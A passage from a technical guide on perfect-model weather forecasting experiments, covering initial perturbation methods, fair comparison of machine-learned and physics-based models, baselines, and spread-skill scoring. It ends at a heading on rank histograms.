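A program can build such a field on a globe from spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns of different lengths that fit around a sphere. It draws a random amplitude for each wave, typically smaller for shorter waves, and adds the waves together. The researcher then scales the result for each variable. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2025) made one set of perturbations this way and another from Perlin noise, a technique that produces smooth random patterns by interpolating between random slopes on a regular lattice.

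Errors may also need to be correlated in time. A model that starts from two successive states, such as GraphCast, can use their difference to estimate how the weather is changing. If the two states have independent errors of size 20, the error in their difference is about 28. If the correlation instead decays exponentially with a time scale of 48 hours, it is 0.88 for states six hours apart, and the error in their difference is only about 10. Martin and colleagues used noise with a Matérn structure, a length scale of 500 km and a time scale of 48 hours. One of their models takes the averages of four successive days as input.

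The researcher also has to set the size of the error for every variable. Martin and colleagues gave each atmospheric variable an error of about 2.5% of its global standard deviation. They tuned this fraction so that DLESyM's errors a week ahead matched those of an operational forecast. They set the error in sea surface temperature separately, at 0.1 K. Using a single fraction leaves only one number to tune, but it doesn't account for analyses being less accurate where observations are sparse.

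The size of the starting errors can also be based on how much real analyses differ. Sanders, Mullen and Baumhefner (2000), in *Ensemble Simulations of Explosive Cyclogenesis at Ranges of 2–5 Days*, studied a rapidly deepening storm in a long simulation and based their perturbations on typical differences between the analyses of major centres. This method probably gives errors that are somewhat too small, because the centres use many of the same observations and the differences don't include errors common to all the analyses.

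### Why noise can shrink before it grows

A model's simulated weather settles into a small fraction of the possible states, called the model's attractor. Outside the tropics, for example, winds and pressures stay close to a balance in which each largely determines the other. Adding noise to each variable separately almost always moves a state off the attractor, and the model's dynamics then remove much of that noise. Unbalanced winds and pressures disperse as gravity waves, and diffusion smooths out the smallest-scale noise. The total error can therefore shrink at first, until the part that the dynamics can sustain grows large enough to dominate.

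For example, suppose a starting error of 20 consists of a part of size 5 that doubles every day and an unrelated part of size 19.4 that halves every day. The total error falls to about 14 after one day, returns to about 21 after two and reaches 40 after three, whereas it would have reached 160 if all of it had doubled every day. After three days, the forecast is about as good as if it had started with only the growing error of 5.

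Anderson and Hubeny (1997), in *A reexamination of methods for evaluating the predictability of the atmosphere*, examined this problem in simple chaotic systems. They argued that only states on the attractor occur, so a study of predictability should follow only the part of the observation error that lies on it. Ignoring this could make the estimated doubling time too short or too long, depending on the system, and they thought an overestimate was more likely in realistic models. They did not find large mistakes in these systems, but warned that the mistakes could be much larger in forecast models.

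Small, unstructured starting errors make a forecast look too good, and ensemble perturbations of the same kind produce too little spread. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) cites earlier findings of this effect in machine-learned models, so it takes its perturbed starting states from ECMWF's perturbed analyses. That solution does not carry over directly to a nature run, because ECMWF's perturbations suit the real weather on their date and the nature run has different weather.

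One remedy is to build the error from the nature run. The researcher takes two unrelated states from the same time of year, subtracts one from the other and scales the difference down. Because both states are on the attractor, winds and pressures in the difference are roughly in balance. Hamill, Snyder and Morss (2000), in *A Comparison of Probabilistic Forecasts from Bred, Singular-Vector, and Perturbed Observation Ensembles*, used such scaled differences to start some of their ensembles. The difference has a realistic structure but is unrelated to the weather on the start date, so it may put large errors where the flow is calm and small ones around a developing storm.

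### Bred vectors

Breeding uses the forecast model to turn noise into patterns that depend on the day's weather. It imitates how errors carry over at a forecasting centre, where each analysis starts from the previous forecast and inherits the errors that grew during it. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction used this method for its ensembles in the 1990s.

Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part I*, adapted breeding to a machine-learned model with six-hour steps:

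1. Shortly before the start date, they added noise with a 500 km length scale to the Z500 field alone.
2. They ran the model for one step with the noise and one step without it.
3. They subtracted one result from the other. The difference now covered every variable, because the model had spread the disturbance to all of them.
4. They scaled the difference to a chosen size, separately for each hemisphere.
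5. They added it to the next state and repeated the process until they reached the start date.

They then added the final pattern to the starting state for one member and subtracted it for another. Each pair averages to the original state, so the perturbations do not shift the initial ensemble mean. In the one-variable example, this pairing would remove the s²/10 term and leave the RMSE at exactly 80.

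Mahesh and colleagues set the size of the perturbations to 0.35 times the model's typical two-day forecast error. They perturbed only one variable at first because adding independent noise to several could make them inconsistent, for instance by making the whole column of air moister but its lower layers drier. In one example, the bred temperature perturbations near the surface averaged 0.56 K over land and 0.27 K over the sea, a contrast that uniform noise would not produce.

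In a perfect-model experiment, breeding needs imperfect analyses from several times before the start date as well as the one at the start. Using the true states instead would use information that no forecaster has. If the researcher makes the earlier analyses by adding noise to the true states, the noise should be correlated in time, or the analyses will jump unrealistically from one time to the next.

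The main weakness of bred vectors is that they tend to become alike. The same few fast-growing patterns come to dominate them regardless of the initial noise, so an ensemble of fifty may contain far fewer than fifty distinct perturbations.

### Singular vectors

A singular vector is the small change to a particular starting state that will grow the most over a fixed period, often two days. Let M be the matrix that turns a small error at the start into the resulting error at the end of the period. The leading singular vector is the pattern p with the largest value of

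size of Mp / size of p.

The leading singular vector is the eigenvector of MᵀM with the largest eigenvalue, and the square root of that eigenvalue is its growth factor. Each later singular vector grows the most among all patterns at right angles to the earlier ones. Which patterns grow the most depends on how one measures their size. ECMWF uses a form of energy that combines errors in wind, temperature and surface pressure.

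M is too large to write out for a weather model, so ECMWF finds M's leading singular vectors with a simplified linear version of its model and an adjoint, a companion program that traces sensitivities backwards in time. For the dataset published in *Ensemble prediction using a new dataset of ECMWF initial states* (Ollinaho, Carver and colleagues, 2021), ECMWF computed 50 singular vectors for each hemisphere and five for each active tropical cyclone, then combined them with random weights into 25 perturbations.

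Some methods don't need an adjoint. Hamill and colleagues added 200 very small random perturbations to each starting state and ran the model for two days from each perturbed state. They found the patterns that dominated the 200 results, then combined the original perturbations in the same way. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) describes another method that starts from random noise and needs only ordinary runs of the model. With Pangu, it produced patterns that grew from the beginning of the forecast.

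Singular vectors identify the errors that would grow the most, whether or not the analysis is likely to contain them. A leading singular vector may even lie in a region with excellent observations. Measuring the starting size relative to the expected analysis error corrects for this, because an unlikely error then counts as a large one. Hamill and colleagues expected this version to perform about as well as the best method in their comparison, but did not test it.

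### Assimilating simulated observations

The most realistic way to make a starting error is to assimilate simulated observations, as in an OSSE. Hamill and colleagues did this as follows:

1. They added random noise to a true state to get a first rough analysis.
2. They ran a 12-hour forecast from it.
3. They took simulated weather-balloon soundings from the nature run at that time and added random errors typical of real soundings.
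4. They combined the forecast and the soundings into a new analysis.
5. They repeated the cycle every 12 hours and used analyses only from the tenth day onwards.

The resulting starting error is larger where there are few observations, it changes from day to day, and the model's dynamics have already shaped it. However, the researcher needs an assimilation system and can no longer choose the size of the error directly. Hamill and colleagues controlled it indirectly by choosing a density of soundings that gave an analysis error of about 7% of the model's climatological error, which is the error of a forecast that always predicts average conditions.

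An ensemble of data assimilations, which Hamill and colleagues call the perturbed-observation method, extends this to the ensemble perturbations. It runs many assimilation cycles in parallel. Each cycle adds its own extra random errors to the same observations and starts from its own previous forecast. The differences between the resulting analyses provide the perturbations. They tend to be large where and when the analysis is uncertain, because uncertainty arises in the parallel cycles in the same way as in the main one.

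The errors that the researcher adds when simulating the soundings are common to all members and contribute to the starting error. Each member's cycle then adds further errors to those soundings, and these contribute to that member's perturbation.

ECMWF combines this method with singular vectors. Lang's lecture *Ensemble Forecasts Initial Perturbation* describes 50 perturbed assimilation cycles that also vary the sea temperatures and the model's physics. To make each member, the centre subtracts the average of the cycles from one of them, adds the difference to its best analysis and then adds a singular-vector perturbation. Until 2019 it ran only 25 cycles and, as Ollinaho and colleagues explain, both added and subtracted each perturbation to get 50 members. An identical-twin experiment, which has no model error, should leave out the variations in model physics.

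### Comparing the methods

Hamill and colleagues tested bred vectors, singular vectors and perturbed observations in an identical-twin experiment. The experiment avoided the differences in models, assimilation systems and ensemble sizes that complicate comparisons between real forecasting centres.

The researchers used a simplified model of mid-latitude weather in a channel 16,000 km long, 8,000 km wide and 9 km deep, with 129 by 65 grid points and eight levels. The channel had no mountains or coasts. They ran the model for 300 days, discarded the first 200 and used the next 90 as the truth. The simulated soundings covered two-thirds of the channel, leaving the rest without data, as if it were an ocean. The researchers ran five-day forecasts with 25-member ensembles from 20 start dates, four days apart.

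The bred and singular-vector ensembles were centred on a control analysis, which came from a single assimilation cycle without extra errors. The perturbed-observation ensemble was tested in two versions. One used the 25 analyses as they were, and the other shifted them so that their average equalled the control analysis.

One of their tests was to forecast the probability of winds above 60 metres per second in the middle of the atmosphere. They graded these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is one if the event happened and zero if it did not. Lower scores are better.

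| Ensemble | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed observations | 0.0215 | 0.0502 | 0.092 |
| Perturbed observations, shifted to the control analysis | 0.0280 | 0.0603 | 0.102 |
| Bred vectors | 0.0290 | 0.0615 | 0.104 |
| Singular vectors | 0.0274 | 0.0636 | 0.104 |

(The published day-5 scores for the last three rows are ten times smaller, almost certainly because of a misplaced decimal point. They would otherwise be far better than the day-3 scores, and they would contradict the paper's statement that perturbed observations won at all three lead times.)

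Perturbed observations beat bred vectors by 26% on day one and about 12% on day five, but most of this advantage came from a smaller starting error. The average of the 25 analyses was usually closer to the truth than the control analysis, probably because averaging the short forecasts between analyses removed some unpredictable detail. When the researchers centred the ensemble on the control analysis, perturbed observations no longer scored significantly better than the other two methods. The advantage may not exist at a real centre. The Canadian weather service, which used a similar method, did not find it, because its control analysis came from a better assimilation system on a finer grid.

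The shifted version is the fairer test of the perturbations, and it still had the important advantage that its spread was larger on days when the error was larger, from the start of the forecast. The spread of the bred and singular-vector ensembles was unrelated to the error at first, because their perturbations had a fixed overall size, and a relationship developed only by day five. The truth also fell outside the range of those two ensembles too often during the first days.

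Singular vectors grew much faster than the other perturbations during the first two days, but this did not improve the forecasts. Forecasters have often favoured fast-growing perturbations because real ensembles tend to have too little spread. Hamill and colleagues concluded that perturbations should represent only the uncertainty in the starting state, and that forecasters should treat model error separately. The experiment supports this well, since slower-growing perturbations gave enough spread when there was no model error. It is weaker evidence against singular vectors themselves, because the approximate versions tested contained unrealistic small-scale noise and their performance in the first two days may not be typical.

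Bowler (2006), in *Comparison of error breeding, singular vectors, random perturbations and ensemble Kalman filter*, repeated the exercise with a much simpler model, Lorenz 95 (also called Lorenz '96), with 300 variables in a ring. Bowler observed every variable at every step with a typical error of 0.1 and ran 1,000 forecasts with 20 members each. The five methods included white noise and two versions of the ensemble Kalman filter, which estimates the uncertainty of the latest forecast from the spread of an ensemble and uses this to weigh the forecast against new observations. Bowler tuned every method so that its ensemble had the right spread after the equivalent of two days.

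White noise did as well as any other method on the usual scores, matching the full Kalman filter. Its spread fell at first relative to the error, then settled close to the right value. Breeding was clearly the worst because its perturbations were so similar to one another. Bowler did not expect white noise to do this well in a weather model. The analysis errors in the experiment were almost uncorrelated between variables, so white noise happened to resemble them, and the Lorenz model has no balance between wind and pressure for noise to disturb.

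Bowler therefore added a harder test, in which the assimilation system used each ensemble's estimate of where the forecast was uncertain. With a fixed estimate, the analysis error was 0.040. The Kalman filter reduced it to 0.017, but white noise reduced it only to 0.037. With breeding alone, the analysis drifted permanently away from the truth. Breeding with some added noise reduced the error to 0.030, because the noise kept the perturbations from becoming alike.

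Other studies with simple models have mostly had similar results. *A comparison of different methods for initializing ensemble prediction* (Descamps and Talagrand, 2006) summarises several such studies as showing a slight but significant advantage for assimilation-based methods over breeding and singular vectors. *The impact of dynamical constraints on the selection of initial conditions* (1997) suggests that restricting perturbations to fast-growing patterns may not be justified, unless weather models behave very differently from the simple models in that study.

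However, random sampling is different from adding noise that matches the observation errors. *Selection of initial conditions for ensemble forecasts in a simple perfect model* reports that noise based only on the observations and their errors gives the wrong set of starting states, even in a three-variable model.

For machine-learned models, the choice of perturbation method may matter less. Almeida and colleagues applied correlated noise, Perlin noise and two kinds of breeding to three such models, with 50 members each, and scored forecasts for August 2022. The method explained 30–50% of the variation in spread after one day for most variables, but less than 10% of the variation in RMSE and CRPS, which depended almost entirely on the model. This fits the one-variable example, in which the perturbations control the spread and hardly affect the error. The two kinds of noise did at least as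 well as breeding. Almeida and colleagues think earlier researchers found noise inadequate because the noise they used was too weak and had no spatial structure.

However, this was not a perfect-model experiment. Almeida and colleagues started the forecasts from ERA5 and also scored them against ERA5, so the unperturbed starting state had no error by that measure. The results show how the models respond to perturbations, but not whether the perturbations resemble real analysis errors.

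The source of the starting error can also determine which perturbation method scores best. If the same noise generator creates both the starting error and one method's perturbations, those perturbations have the right patterns by construction and need only the right size. Even noise that fades unrealistically will then give a spread-skill ratio near one, because the error and the spread fade together. Sharing a generator does little harm when comparing forecast models that all start from the same imperfect analyses. To compare perturbation methods, researchers should produce the starting error by assimilating observations, or at least take it from a source that none of the methods uses.

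## Running different models on equal terms

A researcher can run several forecast models from the same imperfect starting states and compare the results. The comparison is fair only if nothing apart from the models affects the scores. Even then, the model that produced the nature run may have an advantage.

### What to keep the same

Every model should forecast from the same start dates, because some weather patterns are much harder to predict than others. Shared dates also make small differences between models easier to detect. Suppose two models' errors each have a standard deviation of 20 across dates, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If both models run from the same 100 independent dates, the difference between their average errors has a standard error of 0.9. If each model has its own 100 dates, the standard error is 2.8. When one model's forecast is missing for a date, the researcher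 should drop that date for every model. All the models should also have the same starting error on each date.

The models must predict the same quantity over the same period. Averages are easier to predict than instantaneous values, because averaging removes short-lived fluctuations. If one model produces only daily means, the researcher should average the other model's output over the same hours. Martin and colleagues compared their models on a daily mean a week ahead, a weekly mean four weeks ahead and a four-week mean about twelve weeks ahead. Lead time also needs an agreed definition, because seasonal forecasters use the term inconsistently, as Becker, van den Dool and Zhang (2014) note in *Predictability and Forecast Skill in NMME*. They define a forecast for July that starts at the beginning of June as having a lead of one month.

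The researcher then converts every forecast and the nature run to the same grid. A coarse grid hides small-scale detail that a finer model may predict well, while a fine grid penalizes a coarser model for lacking that detail. Mountains also complicate the comparison, because some points at a given pressure level lie below ground and each model has its own terrain. *Skill of Medium-Range Forecast Models Using the Same Initial Conditions* (Magnusson, Ackerley and colleagues, 2022) describes DIMOSIC (Different Models, Same Initial Conditions), a comparison of seven models' forecasts of real weather. The researchers averaged all output onto a half-degree grid, with a spacing of about 55 km from north to south. At each point, they took the highest terrain in any model, added 20% to its height and excluded everything below that level.

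Ensembles should have the same number of members, because a larger ensemble usually has a more accurate mean. If one model needs too much computing to run as often, the researcher can use a random subset of the other's members or a score that corrects for ensemble size. The researcher could also give each model the same computing time, so that a fast machine-learned model produces many more members. That is a reasonable test of what a forecasting centre could achieve with its computer, but the results would reflect ensemble size as well as the models themselves.

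Single forecasts are harder to compare fairly than ensembles. Developers often train machine-learned models to minimise squared error, which pushes the forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes and makes it smooth. A single physics-based forecast is one fully detailed possible outcome, and a slightly misplaced storm adds error both where the forecast puts it and where it really is. Scoring single forecasts by RMSE therefore favours machine-learned models trained this way, as *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains.

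A comparison of three machine-learned models with ECMWF's physics-based model shows that the ranking can depend on the score even when everything else is the same. The comparison used 708 start times in 2022, a year outside all the training data, with one grid and one set of thresholds for record heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model tended to do best when the score covered only the records that occurred. The machine-learned models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms.

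### Models that need different inputs

Models often cannot start from identical files because some need a longer history than others. A fair approach is to make the same imperfect states, covering the same period, available to every model and let each use as many of them as it can.

Martin and colleagues gave the model they compared with DLESyM daily averages for the four days up to the start of the forecast. They included the extra days to make up for the detail lost in daily averaging. A longer history of exact states should add nothing useful, because DLESyM computes each new state from recent states alone.

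When the states are imperfect, however, a model that accepts states from several times can have an advantage over one that accepts only a single state, because errors at different times partly cancel. For example, the temperature of a large area of ocean barely changes over four days. If the errors' correlation decays exponentially with a time scale of 48 hours, errors one day apart have a correlation of 0.61. Averaging four daily values then reduces the error by about 23%, compared with 50% if the errors were independent.

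This advantage should be smaller if the starting states come from data assimilation, because each analysis already contains information from earlier observations. If the researcher adds noise instead, they can measure how much the cancellation matters by repeating the test with the same error at every input time, but identical errors make the change from one state to the next unrealistically accurate.

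### The advantage of the model that produced the truth

Suppose model A produced the nature run and is then compared with model B. Model A has no model error, but every difference between the two models counts as an error in B, even where B is closer to the real atmosphere.

This can reverse the ranking. Suppose that, at some lead time, the starting error alone gives either model an RMSE of 80. Compared with the real atmosphere, A's faults add an error of 60 and B's add 30, while the difference between the two models is 60. If these errors are unrelated to the starting error, their squares add up:

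| Model | RMSE in A's simulated atmosphere | RMSE in the real atmosphere |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | √(80² + 60²) = 100 |
| B | √(80² + 60²) = 100 | √(80² + 30²) ≈ 85 |

Model B is better at forecasting real weather but loses the perfect-model experiment.

The advantage matters most when the starting states are accurate. When started from an exact true state, DLESyM reproduced Martin and colleagues' nature run without error, which the other model could not do. But the other model had lower error in some of the seven-day forecasts that started from imperfect states.

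A machine-learned model trained on A's simulations shares part of the advantage, because it has learned A's behaviour, including its faults. Tests on real weather have a similar problem. Biegert and colleagues note that scoring forecasts against a reanalysis favours models trained on that reanalysis, because physics-based models are not designed to reproduce it.

One remedy is a fraternal-twin experiment, in which an altered version of A produces the nature run. This usually reduces A's advantage without removing it, because the altered version is still more like A than like B.

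Another remedy is to take the nature run from a third model, so that neither competitor forecasts its own atmosphere. The third model may still resemble one competitor more than the other. Magnusson and colleagues compared three-day temperature forecasts in the middle of the atmosphere and found that the two most similar models in the Northern Hemisphere were those of ECMWF and the German weather service. These models share several methods for representing small-scale processes. In the tropics, these two and Météo-France's model were the closest to one another, possibly because all three treat convection, the rising air that produces showers and thunderstorms, similarly. A nature run from the German model would therefore probably favour ECMWF's model over, for example, Japan's.

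### Letting each model serve as the truth

The most thorough remedy is to let each model produce the truth in turn. Becker and colleagues did something close to this with seasonal forecasts for 1982 to 2010 from seven models in the North American Multimodel Ensemble. To test how well a model predicted itself, they treated one of its ensemble members as the truth and the mean of the others as the forecast. They also compared each model's ensemble mean with single members from the other models and with observations.

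Their main measure was the anomaly correlation, which compares predicted and actual departures from normal. It is one for a perfect forecast and about zero for a random one. For three-month average temperatures over northern land outside the tropics, starting a month ahead, the correlations were:

| What served as the truth | Anomaly correlation |
|---|---|
| Another run of the same model | 0.19 to 0.39 |
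| A run of a different model | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| Observations | 0.00 to 0.29 |

Becker and colleagues concluded that every model predicted itself better than it predicted the other models or reality. The gap was much larger for some quantities than for others. For sea surface temperatures in the northern extratropics, the CCSM3 model had a correlation of 0.81 with itself but only 0.15 with observations. Related models could also predict each other relatively well. The two Canadian models predicted each other's sea temperatures in that region with correlations of 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.32 to 0.47 among three of the models with the best record against observations.

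The study was not a strict perfect-model experiment, because each model started from its own estimate of real conditions rather than from another model's states. A low correlation between two models therefore reflects differences in their starting states as well as in the models themselves. CCSM3 started with a random atmosphere and land surface, which partly explains why its correlation with observed land temperatures was zero. The ensembles also ranged from 6 to 24 members, which gave some models a more accurate mean. These problems make the study unreliable for ranking the models, but they do not undermine its finding that models have an advantage when predicting themselves.

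In a stricter version, each model would start from degraded states of every other model's nature run. When comparing two models, the researcher should use only the nature runs that neither produced. With seven models, this leaves five truths for each pair. This would require seven nature runs and up to 49 sets of forecasts, which is now much more practical for machine-learned models than for physics-based ones.

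### Drift and bias correction

A model that starts from another model's atmosphere gradually drifts towards its own climate. If its climate is too warm, for example, its forecasts will tend to become warmer with lead time, whatever the weather. Forecasters usually correct for this by averaging the errors of past forecasts:

bias = average of (past forecast − truth),

corrected forecast = new forecast − bias.

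They calculate the bias separately for each lead time and time of year. In their tests on real weather, Martin and colleagues estimated it from forecasts for the same day of the year in the previous 20 years. Correcting for the bias improved ECMWF's forecasts of land temperature four weeks ahead from 19.3% worse than a baseline made from past years' temperatures to 0.7% worse.

In a perfect-model experiment, the past forecasts should start from a separate part of the nature run or from another run of the same model. A model that forecasts its own atmosphere has no drift to correct, and Martin and colleagues found that correction did not help in that case. If the true bias is zero and a researcher estimates it from 20 independent forecasts, the correction increases the RMSE by about 2.5%.

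Correcting a model's bias using an estimate from the same forecasts being scored makes the errors look too small. Becker and colleagues did this with 29 years of forecasts, and the DIMOSIC researchers did it with 122 start dates. If the cases are independent, this lowers the RMSE by about 1.7% and 0.4% respectively. The effect hardly matters when every model gets the same treatment, but it could distort a comparison between a corrected model and an uncorrected one. Uncorrected scores are also worth reporting, because drift is a real fault of the model.

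### Tuning the spread on separate cases

As with any other tuning, the researcher should set an ensemble's spread on one set of dates and score the forecasts on others. The researcher should also put similar effort into tuning each ensemble, because otherwise the comparison partly measures that effort.

Martin and colleagues varied the spread of the model they compared with DLESyM over the same 400 or so dates that they used to evaluate its seven-day forecasts. Reusing the dates probably made little difference, because the best value they found was the model's standard setting. They followed the stricter rule for a simpler linear model in their real-weather tests, choosing its settings on a separate period.

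### Baselines

Even a fair comparison shows only which model is better, so researchers also need simple baselines to judge whether either is useful. One baseline is a persistence forecast, which is that conditions will stay as they are. To avoid errors from the changing seasons, it can instead hold the anomaly (the departure from normal for the date) constant. If today is 4°C warmer than normal, the forecast for a week from now is 4°C warmer than normal for that date.

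Damped persistence assumes that the anomaly will shrink:

forecast = normal value for the target date + a × today's anomaly.

The researcher finds the factor a by fitting a straight line through the origin to past pairs of starting anomalies x and later anomalies y, which gives a = Σxy / Σx². If a is 0.3, an anomaly of 4°C today gives a forecast of 1.2°C above normal. Martin and colleagues fitted a separate factor for each place, variable and starting month. To make an ensemble, they added random noise as large as the typical error of the fit.

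Deterministic climatology is the average of past years' values for the target date. Probabilistic climatology uses those values as ensemble members, so 20 past years give a 20-member forecast with a realistic range. Both should use the same averaging period as the forecast.

How hard each baseline is to beat depends on the correlation r between today's anomaly and the later one. If anomalies have the same standard deviation σ at both times, the RMSE is σ√(2(1 − r)) for anomaly persistence, σ√(1 − r²) for damped persistence and σ for deterministic climatology with a perfectly known average.

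| Correlation r | Anomaly persistence | Damped persistence | Deterministic climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.98 | 1 |

Plain persistence is therefore a weak baseline for long forecasts. Damped persistence is never worse than the other two in this calculation, but the calculation assumes that the fitted factor and normal values still hold in the test period. In Martin and colleagues' test on real weather, damped persistence scored 9.5% worse than probabilistic climatology for four-week temperature forecasts over land.

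Deterministic climatology ignores uncertainty, so it is easy to beat on CRPS, a score for probability forecasts in which lower is better. In Martin and colleagues' simulated atmosphere, DLESyM's four-week land temperature forecasts had a CRPS of 1.15 K. That was 32% better than deterministic climatology (1.70 K) but only about 1% better than probabilistic climatology (1.16 K).

All the baselines must come from the nature run's model. Suppose temperatures at some place vary with a standard deviation of 2 K, and the real climate is 1 K warmer than the simulated one. A deterministic baseline from real data would then have an RMSE about 12% too large, which would make every forecast look more skilful than it is. *Demo of Perfect Model Predictability Functions*, a guide to the climpred software package for evaluating climate predictions, likewise takes its reference forecasts from the model's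 long control simulation.

The years used for climatology should not overlap with the test period. Martin and colleagues used 20 withheld simulated years. The persistence forecast should start from the same imperfect state as the models, because no forecaster has access to the true state.

### DIMOSIC: the same starting states in real weather

Forecasters can also start different models from the same states in real weather, although they cannot know the exact truth. In an early test, *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations*, Magnusson, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran a model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) from both ECMWF's analyses and those of the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, then compared the results with the two centres' own forecasts. This let them compare different models with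 the same starting state, and one model with different starting states. They scored all the forecasts against the UK Met Office's analysis to avoid favouring either centre. Five to seven days ahead, the starting state had more influence than the model on the average RMSE of the large-scale flow. The model had more influence on systematic errors.

DIMOSIC extended the comparison to seven global models, from ECMWF, GFDL and the weather services of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan. Each model made ten-day forecasts from the same ECMWF analyses on 122 dates, three days apart, between June 2018 and June 2019. The researchers scored most of these forecasts against an average of up to six centres' analyses.

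The project separated the influence of the starting state from that of the model fairly well. The researchers also had forecasts that three of the models made from other centres' analyses instead of ECMWF's. These forecasts had the largest errors for temperatures in the middle of the atmosphere, both in the Northern Hemisphere and in the tropics. When the same models started from ECMWF's analyses, their errors were much smaller and close to those of the other models. Differences in starting states therefore seem to explain more of the usual gap in skill between centres than differences in models do.

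Because the models shared starting states, the researchers could also see how much the models themselves differ. They removed each model's average error and treated the seven forecasts as an ensemble. Three days ahead, its spread was similar to that of an ECMWF ensemble whose members differed only through random changes to the model's physics.

DIMOSIC could not fully separate model error from the shock of starting with another model's analysis. A model's mountains, clouds or humidity may differ slightly from those in the analysis, so it needs time to adjust. Rainfall took about three days to settle. The Canadian model produced far too little rain at first, but when the researchers gave it humidity from its own analysis, it produced too much. ECMWF's model adjusted the least, since an earlier version of it had helped produce the analyses. It also had the lowest errors for most quantities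 and regions, but some of that lead may come from its link to the analyses, similar to the advantage a model has when forecasting its own nature run.

The starting conditions also differed in some respects. Most centres used their own soil and snow data because ECMWF's did not fit their land models. During the forecasts, some models kept the initial sea temperature anomaly fixed, while others calculated changes in the ocean. The researchers could not trace differences in the forecasts to any single component, because the components of a model affect one another.

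The choice of reference also remained a problem. Averaging several analyses avoids favouring one centre but smooths the result. This smoothing may explain why the models' tropical temperatures sometimes differed more from one another than from the averaged analysis. *Tropical Cyclone Forecasts in the DIMOSIC Project* (2023) instead used best-track data, which are specialists' retrospective estimates of each storm's position and strength.

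The project's successor includes machine-learned models and hybrids, which steer a physics-based model towards a machine-learned forecast. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes 122 start dates in 2024, a year chosen because many machine-learned models had trained on data up to 2022 or slightly later. Centres can submit one set of forecasts started from ECMWF's analyses and another started from their own, so researchers can measure how much each type of model depends on its starting state. The archive also contains analyses from five centres, which lets researchers check whether a model still ranks highly when its forecasts are compared with a different centre's analysis.

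## Scoring forecasts against a known truth

The nature run provides the exact true value for every forecast. Researchers condense thousands of errors into a few scores, and any one score can be good even when some aspect of the ensemble is bad. Most scores also change with the number of members, so researchers need to correct for ensemble size before comparing ensembles of different sizes.

### Error, spread and their ratio

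Let x_m be the forecast of member m at one place and time, x̄ the average of the M members and y the true value. The error of the ensemble mean is

RMSE = √(average of (x̄ − y)²).

For a single member, x_m replaces x̄. The average covers all places and start dates. Points on a latitude-longitude grid are closer together near the poles, so each point's weight should be proportional to the area it represents.

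Researchers can average all the squared errors before taking the square root, or they can calculate one RMSE per date and average those. Geer (2015) calculated one RMSE per date in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, a study of forecast testing at ECMWF. Significance tests need a separate value for each date, and large winter errors would probably dominate a pooled average. The two methods give different values, so a comparison should use the same one throughout.

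An ensemble is calibrated if the truth behaves like one more member drawn from the same distribution. The ensemble in the earlier one-variable example was calibrated when the perturbations were as large as the starting error. The truth and the members then scattered around the same centre with a standard deviation of 80. A single member has an RMSE of √(80² + 80²), or about 113, while the mean of a very large ensemble has an RMSE of 80. The member is a good sample of what could happen, but comparing it with another model's ensemble mean would make its model look much worse than it is.

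RMSE also tells a forecaster nothing about how uncertain a particular forecast is. That is the job of the spread:

variance of one forecast = Σ(x_m − x̄)² / (M − 1),

spread = √(average variance).

The spread is the square root of the average ensemble variance. Averaging the variances before taking the root makes the spread comparable with the RMSE of the ensemble mean, which is the root of an average squared error. The spread-skill ratio is the spread divided by this RMSE.

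For a calibrated ensemble, the mean-square error of the ensemble mean is σ²(1 + 1/M), where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. The extra σ²/M arises because the average of a few members misses the true centre by chance. This is why the ratio in the earlier ten-member example was 0.95 and not one. The usual correction is

corrected ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / RMSE.

This is equivalent to multiplying the squared error by M/(M + 1), as *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) does. The paper on NeuralGCM, a machine-learned hybrid model, *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), instead subtracts spread²/M from the squared error. The two corrections agree for a calibrated ensemble but differ for others, as the ten-member example shows:

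| Size of perturbations | Uncorrected ratio | Multiplying the squared error | Subtracting from the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1.69 | 1.77 | 2.00 |

Subtraction recovers the ratio that a very large ensemble would have, provided the members are independent. Multiplication does so only when the ensemble is calibrated, so when a small ensemble is too wide, it understates the excess spread. With 50 members, the last row would be 1.94 for multiplication and 2.00 for subtraction, and the choice would hardly matter.

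The spread-to-RMSE ratio can be one even when the spread is wrong every day. Suppose the typical error is 80 every day, but the spread is 40 on half the days and 106 on the other half. The average variance is then about 80², so the ratio is one, although the forecast is overconfident on half the days and underconfident on the rest. A bias also affects the ratio, lowering it by increasing the RMSE, but enlarging the perturbations in response does not correct the bias.

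To check whether spread is informative from day to day, the researcher can sort the cases into groups by spread and calculate the RMSE within each group. Leutbecher (2024) describes this method in *Ensemble Verification II*, a lecture for ECMWF's training course. In a good ensemble, the RMSE increases in proportion to the spread. Small ensembles tend to fail this test even when they are calibrated. The standard deviation of ten random members varies by roughly a quarter through chance alone, so the group with the most spread includes many ordinary days on which the members happened to scatter widely. As a result, the errors vary less between groups than the spread does.

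Converting forecasts to anomalies can also distort the ratio. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) shows that this happens even with a perfectly reliable ensemble when the climatologies are based on few years. Researchers running an identical-twin experiment can easily avoid the problem by subtracting the same climatology from the forecasts and the truth, so that it cancels out of every error.

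### Rank histograms

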